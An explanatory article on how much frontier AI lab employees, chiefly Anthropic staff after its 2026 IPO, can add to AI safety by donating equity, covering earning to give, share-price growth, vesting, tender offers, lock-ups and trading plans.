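# Donating frontier-lab pay and equity to AI safety: how much it adds to an employee's own work

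## The question, and how pay at an AI lab is made up

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They pay many employees partly in equity (ownership in the employer), and some labs' equity has grown many times in value in a few years. A number of the people who hold it think advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Some of them work on AI safety (research, testing and policy work to prevent this), and some plan to give away part of their equity to fund others who do this work.

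The sums grew very large on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq. The offering valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees may have pledged shares worth about $23 billion. Only part of that will go to AI safety, because the figure covers charities of every kind.

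### The choice

A skilled researcher who worries about AI risk can apply for a grant to work independently, join a university group, a nonprofit or a government institute, or take a job at a lab. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives its recommendation on the lab job as "it's complicated". Labs have stronger models, more computing power and more information than anyone outside, so the same safety work may go better there. But most lab roles speed up the building of systems that may be dangerous, and there are many more good places to work outside labs than there used to be.

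Pay is a small part of that guide, but it is one of the clearest differences between the options. A lab job may leave the researcher with enough money to pay for other people's work, while donations from an academic salary are seldom large enough to hire anyone.

Direct work is what an employee does in the job itself. Donation leverage is the additional safety work paid for by the employee's gifts and whatever the employer adds to them. If a researcher's gifts cover two researchers' salaries at a safety nonprofit for a year, her leverage for that year is two researcher-years, on top of the one she works herself.

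Both amounts depend on what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). If she had turned the job down, the lab would probably have hired someone else, so her contribution is the difference between her work and theirs. 80,000 Hours doubts that this difference is negligible. An offer is some evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, so one more hire means more work done.

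The same reasoning applies to the money, because the lab would have paid the other hire in equity too. Nearly all of her gift is extra if that person would have spent the equity on a house, but much of it is not if that person would also have given to AI safety. This matters most at Anthropic, whose staff have unusually close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and labour do the most good. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined.

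### Earning to give, and how it reached the labs

Earning to give means choosing or keeping a job partly to earn money to donate. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* uses a stricter definition. The job must pay more than the person would otherwise have earned, and the person must believe the job is morally neutral or positive. They must also donate a large part of the extra, typically 20–50% of their total salary, to highly effective organisations that are short of funds.

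Its standard example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google. On a salary of $250,000 he could donate $125,000, nearly twice the $65,000 that a nonprofit's chief executive earned in the same comparison. 80,000 Hours warns against concluding that he did more good than he would have done at a nonprofit, since there may have been no good chief executive in his field waiting for funding. Kaufman left Google in 2022 for a project that monitors wastewater for new pandemics, and now expects most of his impact to come from that work. The comparison also rates the direct effect of his Google job as "neutral", but the direct effect of a job at a frontier lab is the main point of dispute.

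Kaufman's *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012) traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Unger, who argued in 1996 that many law professors should move to corporate firms and donate most of the extra income, and to essays by the animal advocates Jack Norris (2004) and Brian Tomasik (2006). 80,000 Hours, which started in 2011, promoted it as "professional philanthropy" until Tomasik suggested "earning to give". The organization soon became less enthusiastic. In *80,000 Hours thinks that only a small proportion of people should earn to give*, MacAskill (2015) wrote that the share of people for whom it was the best option had gone down over time.

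OpenAI began as a nonprofit, then set up a company in March 2019, partly to "attract employees with startup-like equity" (OpenAI, 2019). Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 was the first by an American company that does little besides frontier AI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June, but it is also a rocket company (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). OpenAI has put off its listing, probably until 2027.

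By then the prospect of lab money had started to change the advice. In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anschell (2026) expected earning to give to become somewhat less valuable and direct work more valuable, because a field with plenty of money runs short of people and projects instead. Anschell works at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety.

### Two kinds of employee

Two people can hold the same job and make the same gift, and yet the gift can count for quite different amounts.

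One kind of donor is the safety researcher who would take the lab job anyway. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) for Anthropic in November 2025, comes close to this type. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he took the job to help design Claude's character, which he thought might be the best way he could help. He treats equity as a complication, because it can make an employee less willing to push for things that hurt the company's sales. Such a person's job does the same good or harm whether or not she donates, so her donations add to its effect, though holding the shares may also affect her judgement.

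The other employee takes the job mainly for the money. His donations have to make up for the direct work he could have done elsewhere and for any harm the job does. Suppose he writes code that makes the next model more capable. 80,000 Hours thinks roles like this mostly accelerate progress towards dangerous systems, and in its page on earning to give it rejects harmful jobs even where the donations might seem to outweigh the harm. He can therefore meet its conditions only if he believes his work at the lab is neutral or good on balance.

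That belief is contested. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is good for the world in expectation, but is "less sure than I'd like to be". He adds that his own decision does not depend on this because his particular role could be good either way, a justification that the earner in the example lacks.

Many employees fall somewhere in between. A rough test is whether the person would still take the job if the lab paid a nonprofit's wage.

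### Salary, bonus and equity

The cash part of lab pay consists of a monthly salary, which doesn't depend on the share price, and a bonus, usually yearly, which depends on how the employee or the company has done. Equity takes several forms, and a change in the share price affects the value of each differently.

A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the strike price, which the company sets on the day of the award. Using that right is called exercising the option. If an employee has 1,000 options with a strike price of $10 and the shares rise to $100, they can pay $10,000 for stock worth $100,000, a gain of $90,000. If the shares fall to $8, exercising would mean paying more than the stock is worth. Employees who joined when the company's valuation was low therefore gain more from options. Exercising also takes cash, and it can bring a tax bill before the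 employee has sold any shares.

Restricted stock units (RSUs) are a promise to give an employee shares once they meet certain conditions, normally a period of service. The employee pays nothing for the shares, so 1,000 units are still worth $8,000 at a share price of $8. Private companies often add a second condition, that the units become shares only once the company goes public or is acquired. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta receive RSUs in companies that have been publicly traded for years, so they can usually sell soon after the shares arrive, though the share price depends on advertising as well as AI.

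For years, OpenAI gave staff its own instrument, profit participation units, instead of RSUs and options, as Sherwood News reported. Each unit was a claim on the company's future profits, with a cap on the total return. OpenAI negotiated the cap in advance with each holder, and any return above it belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Staff who joined earlier had higher caps, according to a speaker in STVP (2024), a recording from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme. Holders also signed an agreement that the company's mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

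OpenAI gave up this arrangement in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a more ordinary corporation (Fortune, 2025). All holders now own the same kind of traditional stock, according to OpenAI's description of its structure. Employees can now keep or donate their share of the largest gains, which under the old terms would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit whatever the employees wanted.

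### From grant to funded work

Between the award of equity and a piece of safety research lie six steps, and value can leak away at each.

1. **Grant.** The company awards a certain number of shares, units or options. The number stays the same while the price moves, so a grant that looked generous can shrink, and options can end up worthless.

2. **Vesting.** This is the schedule by which the employee earns the right to keep the grant. Four years is common in the technology industry, often with nothing in the first twelve months. Whoever leaves early loses the rest, which is one source of the "golden handcuffs" that 80,000 Hours warns about: people stay longer than they think they should.

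3. **Sale or transfer.** Shares in a private company have no open market. Employees mostly wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which the company or its investors buy their shares at a set price. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes one from 2025, in which Anthropic offered to buy up to 20 percent of a long-serving employee's shares, to a limit of $2 million each. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which they trade on an exchange. A lock-up then usually bars existing holders from selling for some months. Many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report that KSL carried. The price can fall in the meantime, and safety work that needed money in 2026 has gone without.

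4. **Match and tax.** Some employers add shares or money to an employee's gift at a fixed ratio, the employer match. This is the one step that can multiply a donation. Tax works in the other direction, and how much it takes depends on whether the donor gives shares or sells them first.

5. **Grant to a charity.** Many donors use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor takes the tax deduction on paying in and recommends grants later. The money can sit there for years. It may also never arrive, since many giving pledges are not legally binding and, as Transformer reports, effective altruists have long worried about "value drift", the fading of a donor's original intentions.

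6. **Work done.** The charity still has to find good people and projects. When many donors fund one field at once, the best projects get their money first and the next dollar buys less, an effect known as crowding. Anschell thinks it not far-fetched that with twice the funding in a field, the next opportunity would be only half as cost-effective.

The steps multiply. Tax aside, the result for one employee is roughly

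added safety work = value of grant × share vested × change in price × share donated × (1 + match) × share paid out in time × share that nobody else would have funded.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher receives equity worth $1 million and leaves after two years of a four-year vesting period, so she keeps $500,000. The share price then triples, making her equity worth $1.5 million. She donates a fifth of it, $300,000, and a 1:1 match doubles this to $600,000. Half of that leaves her donor-advised fund in time to make a difference, but other donors would have covered a third of the work it funds anyway. Despite the match and the higher share price, she has added $200,000 of safety work, a fifth of the original grant. The figure would be $400,000 if she had stayed all four years, or about $33,000 if she had left after two and the price had halved instead of tripling.

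## How much frontier labs pay, and how much the joining date matters

At Anthropic, how much employees can give has often depended more on the year they joined than on their job. Andrew Benson runs Hill, a San Francisco marketplace for shares in private companies. He thinks that people who joined early in very junior roles should end up with more money than those who joined in very senior roles just before the IPO, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. A senior job may pay a few times as much as a junior one, but Anthropic's share price rose more than 300-fold between 2021 and the listing.

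### What a salary can fund

California requires most employers to include a salary range in job advertisements, but not the value of any equity. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner to manage leaders' calendars, arrange conferences and handle expense claims. VCCircle reports a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, and the advertisement described equity only as "a major component of the total compensation".

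The middle of that range is $165,000. A single person in San Francisco with no unusual deductions would pay about a third of it in federal, state and payroll taxes and keep roughly $110,000. Donating 10% of this take-home pay would come to $11,000 a year, while donating 30% would come to $33,000 and leave $77,000 to live on in one of the most expensive cities in America. Even the larger donation is about half the $65,000 salary of the nonprofit chief executive in 80,000 Hours' comparison.

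Researchers usually earn more but lose a larger share to tax. On a hypothetical salary of $400,000, the same person would keep about $240,000, so donating 10% of take-home pay would come to $24,000 and donating 30% would come to $72,000. The larger sum would cover that nonprofit salary, though employing someone costs more than their wage. Jeff Kaufman's donation of $125,000, half his Google salary, is close to the most anyone could give from pay like his.

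Safety nonprofits, universities and funders of independent researchers have no shares to give, so they pay only in money. The $65,000 is one example, not a going rate for AI safety work. A nonprofit with rich backers could match a lab's salary if it chose to, but it would find the equity much harder to match.

Some offers are so large that the distinction between salary and equity hardly matters. *Anthropic Is Now One of the Most Valuable Startups of All Time* (Shibu, 2025) mentions nine-figure pay offers from Meta that Anthropic's chief executive refused to match. These offers are a poor guide to what Meta pays an ordinary researcher, let alone someone in a safety role.

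### The average holding and the typical one

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* puts the average Anthropic employee's equity at nearly $44 million. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had outstanding options over 1.77 billion shares and 1.03 billion RSUs. Those 2.8 billion shares were worth $232.5 billion at the IPO price of $83, and the company had about 5,300 employees.

This is a bad estimate of what a given person can donate. It ignores the cost of exercising the options, though at an average strike price of $2.91 that subtracts only about $1 million per employee. More importantly, it includes equity that employees haven't yet earned. NDTV Profit notes that the RSUs in this total still had a service condition to meet on the day of the listing. VCCircle puts the paper gains on options at $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion, or around $14 million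 per employee, had vested. On the other hand, the average leaves out shares that employees already own from exercising options earlier.

The distribution is also very uneven. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports Hill's estimates that about 5,100 employees, or 96%, hold more than $1 million, as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and about 600 hold more than $100 million. If these numbers are right, the median employee has a little over $10 million, perhaps a quarter of the average. The top 600, about one in nine, have at least $60 billion between them, over a quarter of the whole pool.

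Another research firm, Sacra, has a much more cautious estimate of roughly 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million each. The estimates differ partly because Sacra counts only vested equity, before tax, and assumes a slightly lower valuation of $1.35 trillion. Both firms rely on models. Anthropic's filing doesn't list individual holdings, and Reuters could not verify either estimate. Sacra's figure is more useful for judging how much money could reach charities soon, because employees can't donate unvested shares.

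Much of the inequality comes from how fast Anthropic hired. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of the current staff joined in 2025 or 2026. Earlier employees got options with very low strike prices, averaging 52 cents for those granted through 2023 and $1.30 for those granted in 2024, VCCircle reports. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million of the $1.30 options, worth roughly $1 billion at the IPO price range, before tax and the cost of exercising them.

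RSUs have grown far less than options. Judging by the accounting figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, the average RSU was probably worth between $25 and $30 when Anthropic granted it, so at $83 its value had roughly tripled. For the options, $83 is more than 28 times the average strike price.

Recent grants are still large. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports from the prospectus that the board had approved about 91 million RSUs since the end of June 2026, worth $5.8 billion, or about $64 each. That is $1.1 million per person across the whole workforce. Some of it may have topped up existing staff, and a few large awards could pull the average up, so this average isn't the size of a typical offer. But it suggests that equity can exceed salary for many new employees even if the share price never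 rises again.

### Anthropic's share price from 2021 to the IPO

Before the listing, the best public record of the price was what investors paid in each funding round. Forge, another marketplace for private shares, lists these prices from 2021 onwards in *Anthropic stock*. They are not adjusted for the split on 17 September 2026, when Anthropic divided each share into ten, so they must be divided by ten to compare them with the Nasdaq price.

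The results agree with other reports on the prospectus. Protos gives the same split-adjusted prices for every round from March 2025: $5.61, $14.10, $25.91 and $58.90. Anthropic also bought shares from staff and other holders in April 2026 at $25.9136 each, which matches the February round. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports this figure from the filing. The earlier prices of $0.26, $1.12 and $3.00 also appear in *Anthropic Aktie*, on the German site AktienCheck.

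Forge's dates change the usual account slightly. Investors first paid $3.00 in October 2023, several months before the "early 2024" round, and Amazon was already paying $5.61 in November 2024. Someone who joined in December 2023 therefore arrived after the price had nearly tripled since spring 2023.

The table shows what $200,000 of shares, valued at each price, would be worth at the IPO price and at $126, the closing price on 4 December 2026. It uses unrounded share prices.

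| When investors paid this price | Price per share | Rise to $83 | $200,000 of shares at $83 | The same shares at $126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $0.26 | 323 times | $65 million | $98 million |
| February and May 2023 | $1.12 | 74 times | $14.8 million | $22.4 million |
| October 2023 and March 2024 | $3.00 | 28 times | $5.5 million | $8.4 million |
| November 2024 and March 2025 | $5.61 | 14.8 times | $2.96 million | $4.49 million |
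| September 2025 | $14.10 | 5.9 times | $1.18 million | $1.79 million |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | 3.2 times | $641,000 | $972,000 |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | 1.4 times | $282,000 | $428,000 |
| November 2026 (IPO) | $83.00 | 1 | $200,000 | $304,000 |

Suppose two employees each receive $200,000 of shares when they join, one in March 2025 at $5.61 a share and the other in May 2026 at $58.90. At the IPO price, the first grant is worth about $2.96 million and the second about $282,000. The first employee has more than ten times as much to give, even though the two may do the same work.

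If each gives away 10% of her shares, charities get $296,000 from the first employee and $28,200 from the second. Someone giving 10% of take-home pay from the $165,000 salary, or $11,000 a year, would need almost 27 years to match the first gift and about two and a half years to match the second. Both grants would normally take four years to vest, so the second employee's gift averages about $7,000 a year, less than she could give from that salary. Equity makes up most of what an employee can give when the share price has multiplied or the original grant was very large.

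The first grant also shows why a nonprofit can't easily compete. The $2.96 million works out to $740,000 a year over four years, on top of salary, but at the time of the offer it looked like $50,000 a year, which a nonprofit could have matched.

The same calculation supports Benson's remark about junior and senior staff. At $83, an assistant who received $50,000 of shares in March 2024 would have about $1.4 million, while a senior researcher who received $500,000 in May 2026 would have about $700,000.

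These examples treat the equity as free shares, which is accurate for RSUs but overstates the value of options because it ignores their strike prices. If both people in the first example had instead received options over the same number of shares, with strike prices of $5.61 and $58.90, the earlier joiner would have gained about $2.76 million and the later one about $82,000, a 34-fold difference. In practice, Anthropic set its early strike prices well below what investors were paying, partly because investors' shares carry extra rights, such as getting their money back first if the company is sold for a low price. Relative to the price they have to pay, holders of those early options have therefore done better than the table shows.

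Changes in a company's share price are a better guide to the growth of an employee's equity than changes in its valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at $623 million in 2021 and at around $1.5 trillion at the IPO, an increase of about 2,400-fold. The share price rose only 323-fold because Anthropic had issued many new shares to investors and staff, which made each old share a smaller fraction of the company.

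### After the listing

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the IPO price, and ended the day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They fell as much as 10% in premarket trading the next day, during a broad fall in AI stocks. Gulf News attributed the drop to fear that insiders would sell. Only about 6% of the company was available for the public to trade, so even modest selling could move the price a lot.

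UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reported that the shares closed below $83 in the following week. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November, then rose every trading day from 30 November to 4 December, when they closed at $126.00, then a record. A second AktienCheck article, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), lists several likely causes, including Anthropic's entry into the MSCI world indices, which obliges funds that track them to buy the stock.

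For the employee who joined in March 2025, this meant a holding worth $2.6 million at the low and $4.5 million nine days later. She would have been unwise to promise a charity a fixed sum on either date. The same swings affect how many shares new joiners get. $200,000 buys about 2,700 shares at the November low but fewer than 1,600 at $126.

### The companies that did less well

Anthropic gets so much attention because it succeeded, and an estimate of what AI equity pays suffers from survivorship bias if it is based only on successful companies. A researcher choosing between AI companies in 2021 didn't know what their shares would be worth, and many of the other choices would have left her with much less.

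Forge's page lists other private AI and data companies, and for seven of them it gives both an estimated current price and the price in the last funding round. At the end of October 2026, the estimated price was below the last-round price for four of the seven. SandboxAQ and Glean were down by about a fifth and SambaNova by 40%. Dataminr had fallen from $44.00 to $7.50 a share, so $200,000 of its shares at the earlier price would have shrunk to $34,000. Forge's estimates can rest on very few trades, and none of these companies is a frontier lab. But the list leaves out start-ups that closed, so it may understate the risk of a loss.

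Shares can still lose value after a company goes public. Neil Wilson, a strategist at Saxo Bank, calculated that eight of the ten largest American listings of 2026 were trading below their offer price on 18 November, with an average loss of 23.1%, Gulf News reports. xAI's owner, SpaceX, listed in June at $135 a share. Its shares rose above $200, fell to about $108 and were back near $135 by mid-November, according to WKNO. An xAI employee whose grant was priced near the peak would have lost about a third of its value by then.

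OpenAI's equity has risen more slowly than Anthropic's. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and at $852 billion in its latest round on Forge's list, 2.8 times as much. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, 6.2 times as much. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an AktienCheck article, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below the company's own target for the quarter. OpenAI isn't publicly listed, so it has no daily share price that would show how much this cost its employees.

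### Google, and joining Anthropic now

Google DeepMind staff have had shares that are easy to sell, but no chance of a 300-fold gain. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was already worth roughly $2 trillion in early 2025, and it would have to be worth about $30 trillion to match the rise in Anthropic's shares from $5.61 to $83.

A DeepMind employee can therefore plan a gift with more confidence, and how much she can give will depend mainly on the size of her stock grant. She can also sell her shares as they vest and keep little of her wealth in one company.

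Anthropic is now much closer to Google's position. At $126 a share, its market value was about $1.66 trillion, according to AktienCheck, and another 14.8-fold rise would take it to nearly $25 trillion. The multiples in the table are a poor guide to what someone joining in December 2026 will have to give, because they come from a time when the company was worth a small fraction of what it is now. Someone who receives $200,000 of RSUs at $126, stays for the full four years and sees the price double will have $400,000 before tax. If the price instead falls by the same proportion as Dataminr's did, she will have $34,000.

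## When equity can be turned into money: vesting, tender offers and lock-ups

Shares worth $3 million on paper can't fund safety work until somebody can sell them. Even after the shares vest, the employee has to wait for a sale that the company allows, and Anthropic's staff had few such chances before the IPO. Since then, a timetable in the company's prospectus has limited how much they can sell and when.

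### Vesting

On the usual four-year schedule, a quarter of the grant vests in one go after twelve months (the "cliff") and the rest vests in equal monthly or quarterly parts. If a grant of 48,000 shares vests quarterly after the cliff, an employee who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. She keeps 12,000 shares if she leaves after a year, 18,000 after eighteen months and all 48,000 after four years. Companies often make further grants along the way, each with its own four-year schedule, so an employee who resigns almost always loses some unvested equity.

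At Anthropic's closing price of $126 on 4 December 2026, each further quarter on this schedule is worth $378,000 before tax. If the employee plans to give away a fifth of her equity, leaving one quarter early costs charities about $76,000. She may still be right to leave if she has come to think the job does harm, but every rise in the share price increases the amount she and the charities would lose.

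Employees who leave normally keep equity that has already vested, though until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements put even that at risk. Many companies give leavers about 90 days to exercise their options before they lapse, while others allow several years. At a private company, a leaver may have to pay to exercise her options before she can sell any of the shares. RSUs that become shares only after an IPO avoid this problem, because a leaver who has completed the required service usually just waits for the listing.

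Some labs now let new employees vest equity sooner. OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in 2025, then dropped it for new staff that December, according to the Wall Street Journal, and xAI made a similar change. A researcher who joins OpenAI and leaves after a few months because she decides the work is dangerous now keeps a little equity, whereas under the old terms she would have had none. The change makes no difference to someone who stays four years.

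### Tender offers before the IPO

Vesting did not make Anthropic's shares saleable. Perera (2026), in *The Trillion-Dollar Fracture*, describes a May 2026 notice on the company's help pages stating that any sale or transfer of Anthropic stock without the board's approval was void, and that Anthropic would not recognise the buyer as a shareholder. The notice also covered any "interest" in the stock, which would seem to include workarounds such as selling a claim on shares to be handed over later. Perera thinks the legal position is open to challenge and would depend on Anthropic's bylaws and its agreements with shareholders. But few charities would want to accept shares if they might have to go to court to establish ownership.

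Tender offers were the main approved way to sell. US rules require each one to stay open for at least 20 business days. Employees decide how many shares to offer, up to a limit, and receive cash after the tender closes.

Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open to current and former staff with at least two years' service, The Decoder reported. It used the price from that March's funding round, which had valued the company at $61.5 billion. Each person could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million. An employee with $1 million of shares could sell $200,000 worth. The $2 million cap limited anyone with more than $10 million, so a holder of $50 million could sell only 4%. The service rule excluded everyone who had joined in the previous two years, probably most of the staff of about 800.

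Shares that sold for $2 million in the buyback would have been worth about $29.6 million at the IPO price. A donor who sold in 2025 could fund work immediately, but by waiting could have funded nearly fifteen times as much, provided the work could be delayed.

Anthropic's next tender offer came in April 2026. Protos reports that the sellers included chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and her husband, Holden Karnofsky. They received $25.91 a share, less than half of what investors paid the following month.

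According to unconfirmed figures based partly on private information, staff sales in the 2026 offer totalled about $5 billion, with a limit of $10 million per person before tax. Also according to these figures, donor-advised funds could together sell only $250 million of Anthropic stock. If that is right, the limit held back money that employees had already decided to give away. A fund that receives private shares can't make cash grants from them until it can sell them, so the charity an employee had in mind would have to wait even after she had completed her gift.

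Two offers in about a year were also a poor basis for planning. A nonprofit that wants to hire a researcher needs to know it can pay her next year, but Anthropic's staff couldn't know when the next offer would come, who would qualify or what the limit would be.

In late 2024, when investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.5 billion of shares from its staff. In October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Only those who had held their shares for two years could take part. Anthropic had arranged sales worth billions of dollars by the summer of 2026, but Asianet Newsable, citing The Information, reports that its programmes were smaller than OpenAI's. A new safety researcher at either lab could expect to wait at least two years before selling any equity.

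### Anthropic's lock-up

A few insiders sold shares in the IPO. Existing shareholders supplied 23.65 million of the 980 million shares, according to Mint, and Dario Amodei sold 3.4 million for about $280 million, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. Nearly everyone else had to follow the lock-up.

Many companies release all locked shares on one day, usually 180 days after listing. Anthropic chose to release its shares in stages, some on fixed dates and others tied to its financial results. The table combines the full schedule from Financial Express with the calendar dates and slightly later share counts from *Anthropic Aktie*.

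| When | Most shares that can come free |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026, first day of trading | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| The ten weeks after those results | Five releases of up to 474 million |
| Second trading day after first-quarter results, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | 3.0 billion |
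| The eleven weeks after those results | Four releases of up to 449 million |
| Second trading day after second-quarter results | 562 million |
| The twelve weeks after those results | Five releases of up to 505 million |
| Second trading day after third-quarter results, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | 1.9 billion |

These are upper limits for all holders combined, and nobody has to sell. Non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Mint, citing Business Insider, reports that they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results as a public company in early 2027.

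It is less clear how much of the four releases between December and February belongs to staff. Financial Express says this first stage covers current and former employees along with certain other shareholders. Business Insider's account includes no staff sales between the first day and the results, and the share counts fit that account reasonably well. If 315 million shares are 10% of what staff hold, they hold about 3.15 billion in total, and 35% of that is 1.1 billion, which fits within the 1.7 billion due after the annual results. A charity talking to an Anthropic donor in December 2026 should therefore assume that she can sell 10% now and a total of 45% by the time of the results, and should not count on more.

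The four winter releases total about 1.3 billion shares, more than Anthropic sold in the IPO. Existing shareholders paid an average of $11.49 a share, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, so most would make a large profit even if the price fell by half. Michael Kramer of Mott Capital, quoted in Financial Express, sees a possible parallel in the AI chip maker Cerebras. Its shares listed in May 2026 and stayed near the offer price, then fell at the end of September as locked-up shares steadily became available to sell. Cerebras is only one company, and Kramer doesn't predict the same for Anthropic. Buyers have also known the release dates since the prospectus came out, so the price may already reflect some of the expected selling. Still, a donor who can sell only when thousands of colleagues can also sell can't count on getting today's price.

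### Trading plans

After a lock-up ends, employees still face limits on when they can sell. *Shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's template for that section of a prospectus, makes sales subject to Rule 144, a federal rule on reselling shares that the holder didn't buy in a public offering. It also makes them subject to the company's insider-trading policy, which is unusually strict at Anthropic.

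After their first two chances to sell, most Anthropic staff must use a 10b5-1 plan, named after a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Someone who sells shares while knowing important company secrets can be charged with insider trading. The rule gives her a defence if she arranged the sale at a time when she knew no such secrets. She puts the number of shares, the price and the date in writing, and the sale then goes ahead whatever she has learned since.

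According to Mint, employees can set up these plans only during a five-day window around each set of quarterly results. The SEC requires ordinary employees to wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic has extended this to 60 days for many staff. Other large technology companies generally reserve such plans for senior people and stop everyone else from selling at certain times of the quarter. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the stricter policy lets executives talk to staff more openly about the company's finances.

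This makes donors slow to respond to urgent needs. Suppose a safety nonprofit loses its main funder in June 2027 and asks an Anthropic employee for help. If she has no plan, she must wait for the window around the second-quarter results, probably in late July or early August, and then another 60 days. The nonprofit gets the money in October at the earliest.

A plan works better for regular giving. An employee could schedule a sale every quarter and tell a charity when to expect the proceeds, though not how much they will be. She can set a minimum price, but if the shares trade below it, the charity gets nothing that quarter. Without a minimum, the sale goes ahead even after a crash. Either way, she would be wise to promise a number of shares rather than a sum of money, unless she has savings to cover any shortfall.

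### Whether gifts face the same limits

Lock-ups usually restrict all transfers, including gifts. Many let a donor give shares early to a charity that agrees to the same restrictions, but the charity can't sell them until the donor could have. Anthropic's rules appear to be stricter, since the spring 2027 date in the Associated Press report carried by KSL applies to gifts as well as sales. This is consistent with the staff timetable, which leaves 55% of staff shares locked up after the annual results.

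Even if Anthropic makes the usual exception, charities would not get usable money any sooner. The exception would mainly affect the donor's tax return.

Mint's report on the trading-plan rule mentions only sales, so it is unclear whether the rule also covers gifts. An insider who gives away shares just before bad news can claim a tax deduction at the old, higher price, and the SEC has said that gifts can break insider-trading law for this reason. A careful company might therefore ask staff to plan their gifts in advance too.

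Staff had one approved way to give before the IPO. In August 2026, when they had no way to sell their shares, they donated vested shares to charity, and in October Anthropic matched the gifts with about 28 million non-voting shares, known as Class N, according to Protos. The charities and funds that received the shares still had to turn them into cash. Financial Express reports that other Class N shares, which Anthropic sold privately alongside the IPO, fall outside the lock-up. That exemption may not cover the matching shares, and securities law still limits the resale of the privately sold ones.

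The founders have to wait longest. All seven have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, but from May 2027 the lock-up lets them transfer only up to 29% of their covered shares. If the lock-up covers all their equity, that is about $41 billion at the IPO price, a little over a third of what they have promised. They can transfer the rest after the third-quarter results, or on 18 November 2027 at the latest. Holders of more than 0.5% of the company also face restrictions for up to a year, with some earlier releases. A charity that needs money in early 2027 therefore can't rely on a founder's pledge, unless the money comes from shares the founder has already sold or donated.

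### One employee's timeline

Suppose the employee with the 48,000 shares joined Anthropic in January 2025, when investors were paying $5.61 a share and her grant was worth about $269,000. For simplicity, assume she owns the shares outright as they vest, and that the 10% and 35% limits apply to the 21,000 shares that had vested by the listing.

| Date | Shares vested so far | What she can sell | What she can give |
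|---|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| January 2026 | 12,000 | Nothing | Nothing without the board's approval |
| April 2026, tender offer | 15,000 | Probably nothing, as she has worked there for only 15 months | Probably nothing |
| August 2026 | 18,000 | Nothing | Vested shares, under the company's donation programme |
| 19 November 2026 | 21,000 | 2,100 shares | The proceeds, or probably the same number of shares |
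| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | 24,000 from January | Possibly more, if staff share in these releases | Probably the same as she can sell |
| After the annual results, early 2027 | 24,000 | A further 7,350 shares | The proceeds, or probably the same number of shares |
| By 17 May 2027 | 27,000 | The other 17,550 leave the lock-up, but she needs a trading plan | Probably any vested shares |
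| About July 2027 | 30,000 | First sales under a plan she made around the first-quarter results | Probably any vested shares |
| End of 2027 | 33,000 | Any vested shares, through a plan | Probably any vested shares |

The April 2026 entry assumes that Anthropic applied the same two-year service rule as in 2025. The July 2027 entry could be too late, because she could sell in May if Anthropic lets staff make a plan around the annual results. The 60 days would then pass while the lock-up was still in force. If her grant is in RSUs that become shares only after an IPO, she had no shares to donate in August 2026.

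By the end of 2027 she will have worked at Anthropic for almost three years, and 15,000 of her shares will still be unvested. The last of them vest in January 2029. The lock-up also covers former employees, so leaving early would not get her out of it.

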